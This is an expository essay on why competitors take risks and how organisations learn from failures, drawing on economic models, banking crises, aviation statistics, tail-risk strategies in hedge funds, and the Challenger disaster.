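Selection might also favor risk-taking even if no one calculates the odds. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) examined the long-standing idea that winner-take-all contests eliminate cautious types in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*. In their first model, a very large population splits at random into groups of *m* in each generation. Everyone plays the lottery they inherited. The member of each group with the highest result has *m* offspring, and the others have none.

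Suppose that a safe type always gets 1, while a gambler gets 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise, for the same average of 1. In groups of two, the safe type beats the gambler two thirds of the time and takes over the population. Gamblers take over when groups have five or more members. In a group of five, a single gambler wins a third of the time, which is more than its fair share of one fifth.

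Some gambles do well even when only two competitors meet. A gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise has the same average payoff as the safe option and beats it two thirds of the time. In small groups, selection therefore favours whichever type wins more often, whether or not it takes more risk. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, selection favours the lottery with the best chance of the very highest results.

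When gamblers' risks are independent, each additional gambler gives them another chance of winning. If a single draw decided the result for all the gamblers in a group, they would win a third of their contests with safe players, however many gamblers there were. In groups of five, gamblers would then settle at about a quarter of the population.

The case for gambling is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest and one winner produces the entire next generation, apart from mutations. Suppose one type gets 1 or 2 with equal chance and another gets 0 or 2. The first type is never worse off, but in a large population somebody almost always gets a 2, and the winner is drawn at random from everyone who did. Each type therefore dominates about half the time. Dekel and Scotchmer showed that a type prevails in this setting if it can reach results that the others cannot.

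Some animals compete in roughly this way. Dekel and Scotchmer cite a study of elephant seals in which fewer than 9% of males bred during their lifetimes. They suggest that similar contests among our ancestors might explain why men take more risks than women, but call the evidence indirect at best.

### Leaders and followers

Competitors in a long contest often know who is ahead. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, models a race between two competitors who pay to stay in and can quit at any time. The title refers to the desperate long throw that American football teams attempt when about to lose. Each competitor can make steady progress or take a risk that may move it forward or back. In the basic version, a competitor can win the prize only while it is ahead.

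A follower who is far behind quits, but one who stays in always gambles, even if the risky course is slower on average. If both made steady progress, the gap would never close, and the follower would keep spending with no chance of winning. The leader never gambles if the risky course is no faster on average than the safe one. If it is slightly faster, the leader gambles only when the follower is close to quitting, because a little luck could then make the follower quit. If it is much faster, both always gamble.

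Weak competitors may also gamble to look stronger than they are. In *The Ecology of Risk Taking*, Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser (2004) consider firms whose owners plan to sell them. Investors see a firm's earnings but not its quality or how much risk it took. In their example, a good firm that plays safe always earns 3 and a bad one always earns 2. A bad firm that gambles has a 19% chance of earning 3 and passing for a good one. A good firm would earn slightly more on average by gambling, but a poor result would make it look like a bad one.

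In Degeorge and colleagues' model, if half of all firms are good, the good ones avoid risk and the bad ones gamble. If only a tenth are good, both types gamble. Investors then suspect that even a firm earning 3 is a bad one that got lucky, so a good firm gambles for earnings of 4, which no bad firm can reach. They compared the theory with 24 years of data on 2,462 firms and found that better firms had less variable performance. This fits their prediction, though weak firms may have unstable earnings without choosing to gamble.

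### When there are several prizes

Many contests have more than one winner. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) extends the pace-and-crash game to *N* scientists competing for *K* equal prizes, such as university jobs. Each scientist chooses a project, and projects less likely to succeed are more valuable if they do. The scientists with the *K* most valuable successes each win a prize.

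Fewer prizes lead to more risk, but even a little competition produces a good deal of it. With nine prizes for ten scientists, most choose a project with more than a 10% chance of failure.

Competitors' choices become more alike in larger pools if the number of prizes grows in proportion. When two scientists compete for one prize, a safe project can win because the only rival may fail. When 200 compete for 100 prizes, it is very unlikely that enough rivals will fail to leave a prize for a cautious scientist, so nearly everyone chooses a project with about a 50% chance of success. As the pool grows without limit, the chance of success that everyone chooses approaches K/N, the number of prizes divided by the number of competitors.

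Scientists cluster around one level of risk, as we would expect from the argument about acceptable risk, but for a different reason. The number of prizes determines that level, and scientists would choose the same one regardless of how much harm a failed project would do.

Scientists can also stay out of some contests. Suppose a specialist journal publishes every successful study, while a prestigious one takes at most a quarter of all studies. If the prestigious journal is worth twice as much to a scientist, half of a large field aims for it with projects that have a 50% chance of success, and the rest choose safe projects for the specialist journal. If it is worth five times as much, everyone aims for it with projects that have a 25% chance. The share of projects that fail rises from 25% to 75%.

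Gross and Bergstrom also draw on older solutions for two rivals of unequal skill, in which the more skilled one takes more risk. In Liu's race and among Degeorge and colleagues' firms, the stronger competitor usually takes less. Being strong leads to caution only when a competitor has something to lose, and a skilled scientist in this contest has no lead or reputation to protect. That scientist can attempt problems that the other would probably fail to solve.

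### Limited liability and banks

A company's owners have *limited liability*, which means they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Creditors bear any further loss. This makes risk more attractive to owners even when they have no rivals.

Suppose a bank's owners invest $5 and its depositors $95, on which the bank pays no interest. Safe loans always return $101, leaving the owners with $6. Risky loans return $106 with a probability of 80% and $75 otherwise, or $99.80 on average. The owners receive $11 if the risky loans succeed and nothing if they fail, or $8.80 on average. They therefore prefer the risky loans, even though these return less overall, because the depositors or their insurer would bear $20 of the loss if the loans failed.

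If the owners had invested $25 and the depositors $75, the owners would bear the whole loss. Safe loans would leave them with $26 and risky ones with $24.80 on average, so they would choose the safe loans.

Owners have even less to lose when a bank is close to bankruptcy. Suppose the first bank's loans have fallen in value to $90, less than it owes its depositors. If the bank plays safe, its owners get nothing. If it instead takes a gamble, it has a one in four chance of turning the $90 into $100, and otherwise is left with $60. The gamble loses $20 on average but is worth $1.25 to the owners. Dutta and Radner's firms became more careful as their money ran out, but those firms had no creditors to bear their losses.

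Owners can become cautious again if their bank's future profits are large enough. The risky loans give the owners of the first bank an extra $2.80 on average, but carry a 20% chance of losing the bank. If its future profits are worth more than $14, the expected loss from that risk is more than $2.80, so the owners choose the safe loans.

In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley used this reasoning to explain a wave of American bank failures. More than 1,600 federally insured banks failed or needed government assistance between 1980 and 1994. Since the 1930s, banks had paid the same rate for deposit insurance regardless of their risk, but failures had been rare for decades. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made a banking licence valuable, and that relaxing those limits left owners with less to lose. Large banking companies with a higher market value relative to their assets held more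 capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors considered them safer. However, a high market value can also reflect good management, and falling oil and farm prices ruined many banks in the same period.

In 2005 John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued that competition can make banks safer, because borrowers also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a borrower can spend a $100 loan on a safe project that returns $120 or a risky one that has an 80% chance of returning $123 and otherwise returns nothing. At 5% interest, the safe project earns the borrower $15 and the risky one earns $14.40 on average. At 12%, the safe project earns $8 and the risky one $8.80. A bank without rivals can charge the higher rate, which leads its borrowers to choose the risky project and default more often.

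David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 that both arguments can be right. Lower interest rates reduce defaults, but they also reduce what a bank earns from loans that borrowers repay, and those earnings help it survive defaults. In their model, the risk of bank failure can fall and then rise as more banks enter the market.

The evidence is mixed too. Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss studied 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries and reported in 2009 that banks with more market power had riskier loans but were safer overall, partly because they held more capital. In 2016 Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability, though the estimates depended on how researchers measured the two.

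Many of these studies compare banks that also differ in other ways. In 2022 Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck used a nineteenth-century American law to address this problem. Founding a national bank required $50,000 of capital in towns of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in somewhat larger ones. Where entry was cheaper, banks lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. This is stronger evidence for Keeley's side, because a population threshold has little to do with how well local banks are run. These banks had no federal deposit insurance, so competition can increase risk even without it. The result may not apply to large modern banks, which compete across whole countries.

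### What restrains contests

Keeley's argument can be tested in the pace-and-crash game by adding more races. Suppose that a rival who crashes is out for good and a newcomer takes its place, while survivors go on to the next race. After each race, there is a fixed chance that the series ends. A crash now costs a rival its expected future prizes as well as the current one. If that future is worth *P*, the average chance of crashing satisfies

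Np^(N−1) + p^N + NPp = 1.

Solving for *p* and *P* together gives the average chance of crashing in each race:

| Rivals | A single race | Series expected to last 10 races | Series expected to last 100 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 18% | 7% |
| 3 | 53% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | 77% | 63% | 50% |

When rivals expect to race many more times, two are much more careful than ten, because each of ten can expect only a small share of the future prizes. This matches Keeley's claim that competition increases risk by making a place in the market less valuable. Even two rivals are far from safe, since a driver with a 7% chance of crashing in each race crashes after about 15 races on average, in a series that should last for 100.

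More rivals can have the opposite effect if a crash causes a loss that does not depend on the contest, such as the loss of the use of a hand. In Abraham's model, every crash carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is as large as the prize, the average chance of crashing is 24% with two rivals, 26% with three and 10% with ten. In a large field, each rival has so little chance of winning that most hold back. The effect of adding competitors on risk therefore depends on whether it also reduces what they stand to lose.

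Competitors also take less risk when judging is imprecise. Gross and Bergstrom point out that scientists have less reason to attempt a difficult project if the judges cannot reliably tell a brilliant result from a good one. Abraham finds that firms likewise take less risk when customers do not always choose the boldest surviving firm.

Organisers can reduce risk most directly by rewarding competitors below first place. In the contest between ten fund managers whose asset loses $4 a year, the average manager finishes with $47 if the winner gets the whole bonus. If everyone except the last gets an equal share, managers stop after about five months on average and finish with about $98. Lower prizes don't reduce risk in every contest. In Liu's race, a follower may stay in because there is a second prize, and followers who stay in gamble.

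Some organisers want competitors to take risks. Nutz and Zhang proved that giving the whole prize to the winner always maximises the winner's average result. When the fund managers' asset has no trend, the winner finishes with $526 on average under that rule, but with only $111 if all but the last-placed manager share the bonus. The sponsor of an architecture competition needs only one outstanding design, so a single large prize serves it well. An investor with money in all ten funds would instead want the bonus shared.

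## What competitors learn from failures

Organisers can reduce risk by changing the prizes, but competitors also change their own behaviour when things go wrong. This can happen much faster than bankruptcy removes reckless competitors. Suppose 100 firms use a practice that gives each an independent 1% chance of ruin every year. If no firm drops the practice, it takes about 69 years before half are ruined.

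A firm learns faster from its own losses only if some are small enough to survive, because a ruined firm cannot apply the lesson. If the same practice also causes a survivable accident about once every ten years, a firm waits ten years on average for its first warning. Firms that watch each other can learn much sooner. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 firms is ruined within a year, and a 95% chance within three years. If all the survivors then drop the practice, the trade has usually lost only one or two firms. In a trade of five firms, though, the first ruin takes about 20 years on average.

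Seeing a rival fail may still not persuade a firm to drop the practice that caused the failure. The practice brings an advantage as long as nothing goes wrong, and a firm that drops it alone loses that advantage while its rivals keep theirs. A rule that binds every firm removes this problem, and it also covers firms that never heard of the accident or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Many space launch procedures come directly from the lessons of failures, according to The Space Review's *Actually, we need more successful failures*.

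### The hot stove effect

People who have a bad experience with an option tend to avoid it, so they never find out whether the experience was just bad luck. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name recalls Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and "would never jump even on a cold stove" (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

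Suppose a safe option always pays $1, while a risky one pays $3 or nothing with equal chance. The risky option is better because it averages $1.50. A learner who does not know this tries the risky option and sticks with it until its average payment so far falls below $1, then switches to the safe option for good. Half of all learners get nothing on their first try, so they never choose the risky option again.

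To find how many give up eventually, count +2 for each win and −1 for each loss. The average payment is below $1 exactly when this count is below zero. Let *x* be the chance that the count ever falls below zero. A loss on the first try is enough. After a win the count stands at 2, and it must fall by one three times over, so

x = 1/2 + x³/2.

The solution below one is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. Most learners therefore end up with the worse option, and their own results seem to justify that choice.

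Learners eventually correct the opposite mistake, overrating a bad risk, because they keep taking it. If the risky option paid $1.50 or nothing, for an average of 75 cents, some learners would win at first and overrate it. They would keep choosing it until the average they had seen fell below $1. Learners thus abandon many good risks and eventually drop all the bad ones, which leaves them more cautious as a group than the odds justify. This applies to risks that fail often enough for learners to see a failure early, not to those that fail so rarely that most learners never see one.

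Learning from their own results can also lead competitors to make opposite choices. In the $3 example, all learners face the same odds, but 38% keep taking the risk forever and the rest stop permanently.

The bias appears even when a learner tries an option less often after a poor start without abandoning it completely, as Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his example, the payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more if below. The learner's expected final average is −0.14, and 58.7% of learners finish with an average below zero.

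This happens because later draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more bring the expected average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, one more brings it up only to about −0.67. In this example, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so it is greatest for the most variable options. It fades if the learner keeps sampling long enough.

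Perfect reasoning does not remove the problem entirely. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners who each have a different option and know how good such options are on average and how much they vary. Their estimates are correct on average. But if the options' values and payoffs are both normally distributed, and learners sample more after a good first impression, most finish with an estimate below the average option's value. The average stays correct because a minority have estimates that are further above that value.

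Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory all reduce the bias. In the $3 example, a learner who always tries the risky option three times before judging it eventually gives up on it in about 42% of cases, instead of 62%. But patient learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. If one of these can ruin them, it may do so before the trial ends.

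Denrell and March argue that selection has the same bias, because it also multiplies whatever has succeeded so far. Suppose three firms try a new method with the odds of the $3 option, and each closes if its first attempt earns nothing. All three will close one time in eight, leaving no firm to show that the method was worth using.

A 2016 study by Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin, described in the research summary *Hot Stove Effect*, provides some evidence of the effect among managers. Executives who had worked at a firm that went bankrupt or suffered another financial shock later ran their companies with less debt and less investment. Their experience may have made them too cautious or taught them something true about debt. Boards that wanted caution may also have picked such executives.

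### Learning from other people's results

Learners who pool their results are less likely to give up on a good option. If ten people each try the $3 option once and share what they earned, their average is below $1 about 17% of the time, compared with 50% for one person. With a hundred people, the average is almost never below $1.

Rivals seldom publish their results, but they can often see what others are doing. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) models people who see each other's choices but not each other's earnings. A person learning alone comes to prefer the safe option after giving too much weight to recent results or following the best-looking option too strictly. In a group, a few members who still choose the risky option can lead the others to try it again and get the fresh results they lacked.

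Toyokawa and Gaissmaier then ran an online experiment in which 185 people chose alone between safer and riskier options and 400 did so in groups of two to eight. Being in a group reduced people's aversion to risk where taking the risk paid off. This effect depends on people copying each other moderately. In earlier models, where other people's beliefs entirely determined what each person did, groups exaggerated the bias.

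A group whose members share their choices but not their results can also copy a dangerous practice. Among firms, a risky method may look popular and profitable for years while its users do not disclose the accidents. The pooled $3 results help because they include the failures.

### Rockets, railways and airliners

Rocket launches are useful for studying how organisations learn, because launch failures are hard to conceal. In *Failing to Learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used orbital launch records from 1957 to 2004 to examine how organisations' successes and failures each affected their later performance. They found that organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. The organisations also forgot what they had learned from successes more quickly than what they had learned from failures, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds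 organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

One reason may be that people examine failures much more closely than successes. A routine flight doesn't prompt an investigation like the one that followed the breakup of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which killed its crew of seven. Investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

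Luck can look like learning in data of this kind. An organisation that loses its first two rockets to bad luck will probably do better with the next two even if it changes nothing. Rockets also became more reliable over the decades as engineers everywhere improved them, so a researcher must separate what each organisation learned itself from the progress of the whole industry.

Studies suggest that what transport companies learn from accidents depends on the kind of accident and on how the companies compare with others. In a 2002 study of American airlines between 1983 and 1997, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer accidents, perhaps because varied causes prompt a deeper search for what went wrong. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001 and found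 that railways with accident rates close to the level they aimed for learned mainly from their own experience, while those far above or below it learned more from other railways.

The record of commercial aviation covers far more trips. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, publishes yearly figures for scheduled flights. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from ICAO (2025), and those for 2025 from ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*:

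| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

Changes in deaths and accidents from one year to the next are weak evidence of changes in safety. A single crash accounted for 260 of the deaths in 2025. ICAO counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, but if the true average were seven a year, chance alone would produce four or fewer in about one year in six, and ten or more about as often. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts accidents differently and recorded a rise in fatal ones, from seven to eight. Its overall accident rate for 2025 was 1.32 per million flights, slightly worse than the five-year average of 1.27, according to Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report*.

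The fall in the risk of flying over several decades is far too large to be chance. ICAO's figure for 2025 is 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about one per 12.8 million. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk between 1968 and 1977 was about one death per 350,000 boardings. The two measures differ slightly, but on these figures flying has become more than thirty times safer.

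Airlines have probably become safer because investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators then impose changes on every airline, including those that have never had a crash. Bankruptcy cannot explain much of the improvement, since airlines usually fail because of debt, fuel prices or a lack of passengers. Better engines and navigation would have made flying safer anyway, so not all of the improvement comes from learning. Learning also depends on prompt reports, and IATA is concerned that delays in accident investigations are holding back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

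Aviation only partly fits the argument about acceptable risk. Common rules keep airlines from taking very different risks, but the level of risk has fallen for decades instead of settling. One reason may be that authorities add a rule after a crash and have little occasion to remove it later. A ban can also create a hot stove effect, because once nobody may use a practice, nobody can learn from new results that it was safe after all.

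### Banks that lost heavily twice

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted American hedge fund, nearly collapsed, and bank shares fell sharply. If banks learn from losses, those that suffered most in 1998 should have been better prepared for the crisis that began in 2007.

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, tested this with 347 American banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006. They compared how far each bank's shares fell between 3 August 1998 and their lowest point that year with the return on the shares from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose shares fell further in the 1998 crisis tended to lose more in the later one, by 0.66 percentage points a year for each extra percentage point lost in 1998.

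By the end of 2009, 26 of the banks (7.5%) had failed. A bank whose shares had fallen 12.5 percentage points further than another's in 1998 was about 5 percentage points more likely to fail, after allowing for differences such as size and debt.

The pattern came mostly from the fifth of banks with the worst results in 1998, which did much worse than the best fifth in the later crisis. The groups in between did not differ clearly from the best. Fifty-one banks were in the worst third both times, compared with about 39 expected by chance, but many banks that did badly in 1998 came through the next crisis reasonably well. Among the smaller half of the banks, losses in 1998 did not predict later losses.

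Fahlenbrach and colleagues checked whether banks' losses in the two crises were linked because the same people had repeated their mistakes. The chief executive of 1998 was still in charge in 2006 at 43% of the banks, but the link was about as strong at banks with a new chief executive. The researchers also checked whether the banks that did badly in a crisis did badly all the time, and found that whatever these banks had in common mattered only in a crisis. Returns in a calm part of 1997 did not predict losses in 2007 and 2008, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in 2005 and 2006.

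The banks that did badly in both crises had grown faster than the others before each one. Before the second, their assets grew about 70% faster. They also had about 30% more leverage, meaning more assets for each dollar of the owners' money. Short-term borrowing made up 18% of their liabilities in 2006, compared with 8.5% at other banks. Lenders can refuse to renew short-term loans in a panic, and a bank may then have to sell assets at a low price. But differences in growth and borrowing did not fully explain the link between banks' performance in the two crises.

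Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) describes the findings as consistent with a persistent risk culture or business model. If a bank's habits can outlast its chief executive, replacing the people at the top after a loss may not change how much risk it takes. Asking managers whether they have learned doesn't help much either. In 2008 the head of Lehman Brothers, who had also run it in 1998, said "We learned a ton", and the bank went bankrupt that September.

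The study does not prove that banks learned nothing. Fahlenbrach and colleagues acknowledge that some banks may have bought assets that seemed safer but then did unexpectedly badly. The sample also leaves out banks that disappeared between the two crises, which may have included some of the most reckless. A bank can also understand its losses and still choose to take the same risk, if its owners expect the profits of good years to outweigh an occasional disaster. Limited liability makes that choice more attractive.

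These banks did not become too cautious, contrary to what the hot stove effect might suggest. This is probably because a bank has to keep lending and borrowing after a bad quarter, so later good results dilute the bad one. Bank shares rose by 18% on average in the six months after their low point in 1998. However, banks with stronger rebounds did not do clearly worse in the later crisis once other differences were taken into account, which is evidence against the idea that a quick recovery made them forget the earlier one.

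### Risks people ran and risks they accepted

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr extended the idea of learning from failures to society as a whole. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, researchers can infer how much risk people accept from accident records, without asking them. Starr compared death rates from activities such as driving and flying with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.

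For Starr to be right, trial and error must lead to risks that are tolerable, not just survivable.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues replied that past risks show what people were exposed to, not what they accepted. People may not have known about a danger, or may have had no affordable way to avoid it. A miner in a town where the mine is the only employer takes its risks whether or not he finds them reasonable. The researchers asked 76 people in Oregon about thirty activities and technologies, and the respondents considered most of these too risky as they were.

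Surveys also have a weakness, because people can tell a researcher that cars should be safer without giving anything up. Somebody who buys a cheaper car without the best safety features has at least given up some safety to save money. But that choice is informative only if the buyer knew the danger and could have afforded the safer car, and accident statistics do not record either of these.

Trial and error can produce the balance Starr described only if the people harmed can get somebody to correct the error. Air passengers are in a fairly good position, because a crash is impossible to hide, kills the crew along with the passengers and frightens away customers. People who fall ill after breathing a factory's fumes for twenty years may never learn the cause, and the factory can continue as before. The deaths it causes would then appear in the statistics as a risk that society had accepted.

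Even aviation is a difficult case for Starr. Anyone applying his method in the 1970s would have concluded that people accepted about one death per 350,000 boardings. Starr could answer that corrective steps were still under way, and that passengers wanted more safety as they became richer and safety became cheaper. But then the accident rate at any given date shows only how far the corrections have gone, not whether people are content with the remaining risk.

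## Failures too rare to correct behaviour

Airlines make nearly 39 million scheduled flights a year, so even a tiny risk per flight produces accidents for investigators to study. Few other organisations get that many chances to learn how dangerous their habits are. A firm that runs a *tail risk*, a small chance of a very large loss, may see only good results for decades, and so may the rivals that imitate it.

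### Judging risk from a clean record

Suppose a firm has carried out *n* trials without a failure, and that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper limit on *p*, look for the value at which a record this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean trials, the firm can rule out a failure rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%. It needs about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, and about three million for 1 in a million.

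When failures are rare, a clean record does little to distinguish a safe practice from a dangerous one. If the risk of failure is 1 in 1,000 per trial, the chance of 100 clean trials is about 90%. If the risk is 1 in 100, the chance is still about 37%. A clean record of that length therefore favours the lower risk by only about 2.5 to 1. Somebody who thought the two risks equally likely beforehand should give the lower one a probability of about 71%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 clean trials.

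Of 100 firms that each run an independent 1% risk of ruin every year, about 82 survive 20 years. Each survivor's own record is consistent with any yearly risk up to about 14%. If all 100 firms pooled their records, they would find about 18 ruins in 1,800 years of business, which is close to the true rate of 1% a year.

Pooling firms' experience doesn't help them judge a shared risk. If a single event would ruin all 100 firms at once, and has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that they all survive 20 years. Their combined 2,000 years without the event are then no better as evidence than one firm's 20 years.

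### Selling insurance against rare events

A competitor can also improve its results by taking on a tail risk, until the loss occurs. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) showed how an investment manager with no skill can imitate the record of a skilled one this way. In its example, a manager called Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if the stock market ends the year above a certain level, which has a 10% chance of happening. Buyers pay a fair price of $100,000 per contract, so Oz collects $11.1 million and the fund has enough to cover every contract. He puts all the money into Treasury bills that yield 4%.

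In nine years out of ten, Oz owes the buyers nothing, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. In the remaining year he pays out $111 million, and his investors keep only the interest. On average, before fees, they earn about as much as the Treasury bills alone would have paid. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year and 20% of its profits above the Treasury rate. He can expect to earn more than $19 million in five years, and has a 59% chance of avoiding a crash in that time.

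The method works for any target. Suppose a manager with *w* dollars wants to multiply them by *x*, over and above the return on a safe investment. He sells contracts on an event with probability 1 − 1/x, at a fair price of 1 − 1/x for each dollar he promises to pay. If he promises *q* dollars in total, he can cover them all when

w + (1 − 1/x)q = q,

which gives q = xw. With probability 1/x the event does not happen and he keeps *xw* dollars. Otherwise he has nothing. His average result is *w*, so he has added no value. If he aims to beat the safe investment by a fraction α every year, his chance of avoiding a crash for *T* years is 1/(1 + α)^T. Foster and Young's figures are:

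| Extra return each year | No crash in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Suppose that 50 honest managers hold the safe investment, while 50 imitators each add a false 5% a year by selling insurance against separate events. After ten years, about 31 imitators are left, and each of their funds is about 63% larger than an honest one. As a group, the imitators have no more money than the honest managers. But the 31 best records all belong to imitators, so investors who pick a fund by its record will choose one of them and move money towards the hidden risk.

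Foster and Young examined several ways to keep imitators out by changing how managers are paid. Some contracts pay a bonus only when a fund exceeds its highest past value, but this does not stop an imitator, whose fund rises every year until it crashes. Even if investors held back the whole bonus for ten years, an imitator who adds 10% a year to a $100 million fund, with interest rates at 5%, would have a 39% chance of a final bonus of about $43 million, besides the yearly fees. Making managers invest their own money in the fund does not deter an imitator who cares only about the average outcome, because that money neither gains nor loses on average.

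Any fine for crashing that is large enough to keep out imitators also makes it pointless for a skilled manager to open a fund. Let φ be the manager's total fee for a clean record, *X* the factor by which the fund beats the safe investment over its whole life, and δ a deposit that the manager forfeits in a crash. An imitator collects φ with probability 1/*X* and loses δ otherwise, so the fine deters him if φ is less than δ(*X* − 1). But a skilled manager could gain δ(*X* − 1) for certain by investing the deposit privately, which in that case is more than the fee for running the fund.

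The later journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate the skilled from the unskilled by past returns alone, so investors need to see what the fund holds. The result assumes that imitators don't mind risk and can sell their contracts at a fair price, and it does not show how many real managers behave like Oz. A manager who sincerely believes in a strategy like Oz's produces the same record and the same crash as a fraud.

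### Drift towards the edge of safety

The manager of Oz's fund chooses the tail risk, but Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how an organisation can take on more and more of it without anyone deciding to. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictures daily work as movement within three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the firm out of business, crossing the second gives the staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third leads to an accident.

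Managers cut costs to keep the organisation away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to keep their workload acceptable. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas. They keep the variations that save money or effort, so the organisation drifts towards the boundary where accidents happen. Accidents should push it back, but they may happen only once in a generation, while people feel costs and workload every day.

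Dangerous industries usually have several safeguards against the same accident. This makes drift harder to notice, because when one safeguard lapses, the others can still prevent an accident. Suppose that a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time, and that an accident happens only if all three fail in the same operation. The chance of an accident is 1 in a million per operation. If staff neglect one safeguard until it stops working, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, but the plant still has about a 90% chance of completing its next thousand operations without an accident. If a second safeguard also stops working, the chance rises to 1 in 100 per operation.

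The people who weaken the safeguards may work in different departments and know nothing of each other's decisions. Rasmussen found this pattern in the case of a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, loading, timetable and number of passengers had all reduced the margin of safety. He argued that blaming the last person to make a mistake explains little, because with the margin so reduced, some other ordinary mistake would have caused an accident sooner or later.

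Wider safety margins may not last, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter drift only while they continue. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundary visible, so that people know how close they are and can practise recovering near it.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites a review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of related dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the account is coherent but not that drift is common. Rasmussen built his case largely on accidents. Organisations that drifted but corrected themselves leave no accident report, so it is hard to say how often drift ends in disaster.

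### The decision to launch Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, knew the seals worked less well in the cold and had recorded seal erosion on earlier flights. The night before the launch, they formally recommended waiting because the forecast was so cold, but managers overruled them.

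All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. That record could rule out a risk above about 12% per flight, but little else. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights in a row were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

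The condition of the seals was much more informative than the safe landings. Before the launch, the discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged seals. Some of these were in warm weather, so cold did not stand out as the cause. The commission also examined the flights without damage. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights where the joints were at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for Challenger was below freezing.

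NASA had reassured itself that the worst erosion went only a third as deep as an O-ring could survive, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Any erosion showed that the joint was not working as intended, so nobody could know how deep it would go next time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Each safe flight with damaged seals made damage more acceptable on the next one, until people regarded it as normal. *Dysmemic Pressure* puts more weight on incentives, since NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule and judged programme managers by how often they launched. The two explanations are compatible, because pressure gave managers a reason to keep flying and the safe landings let them believe they were not gambling.

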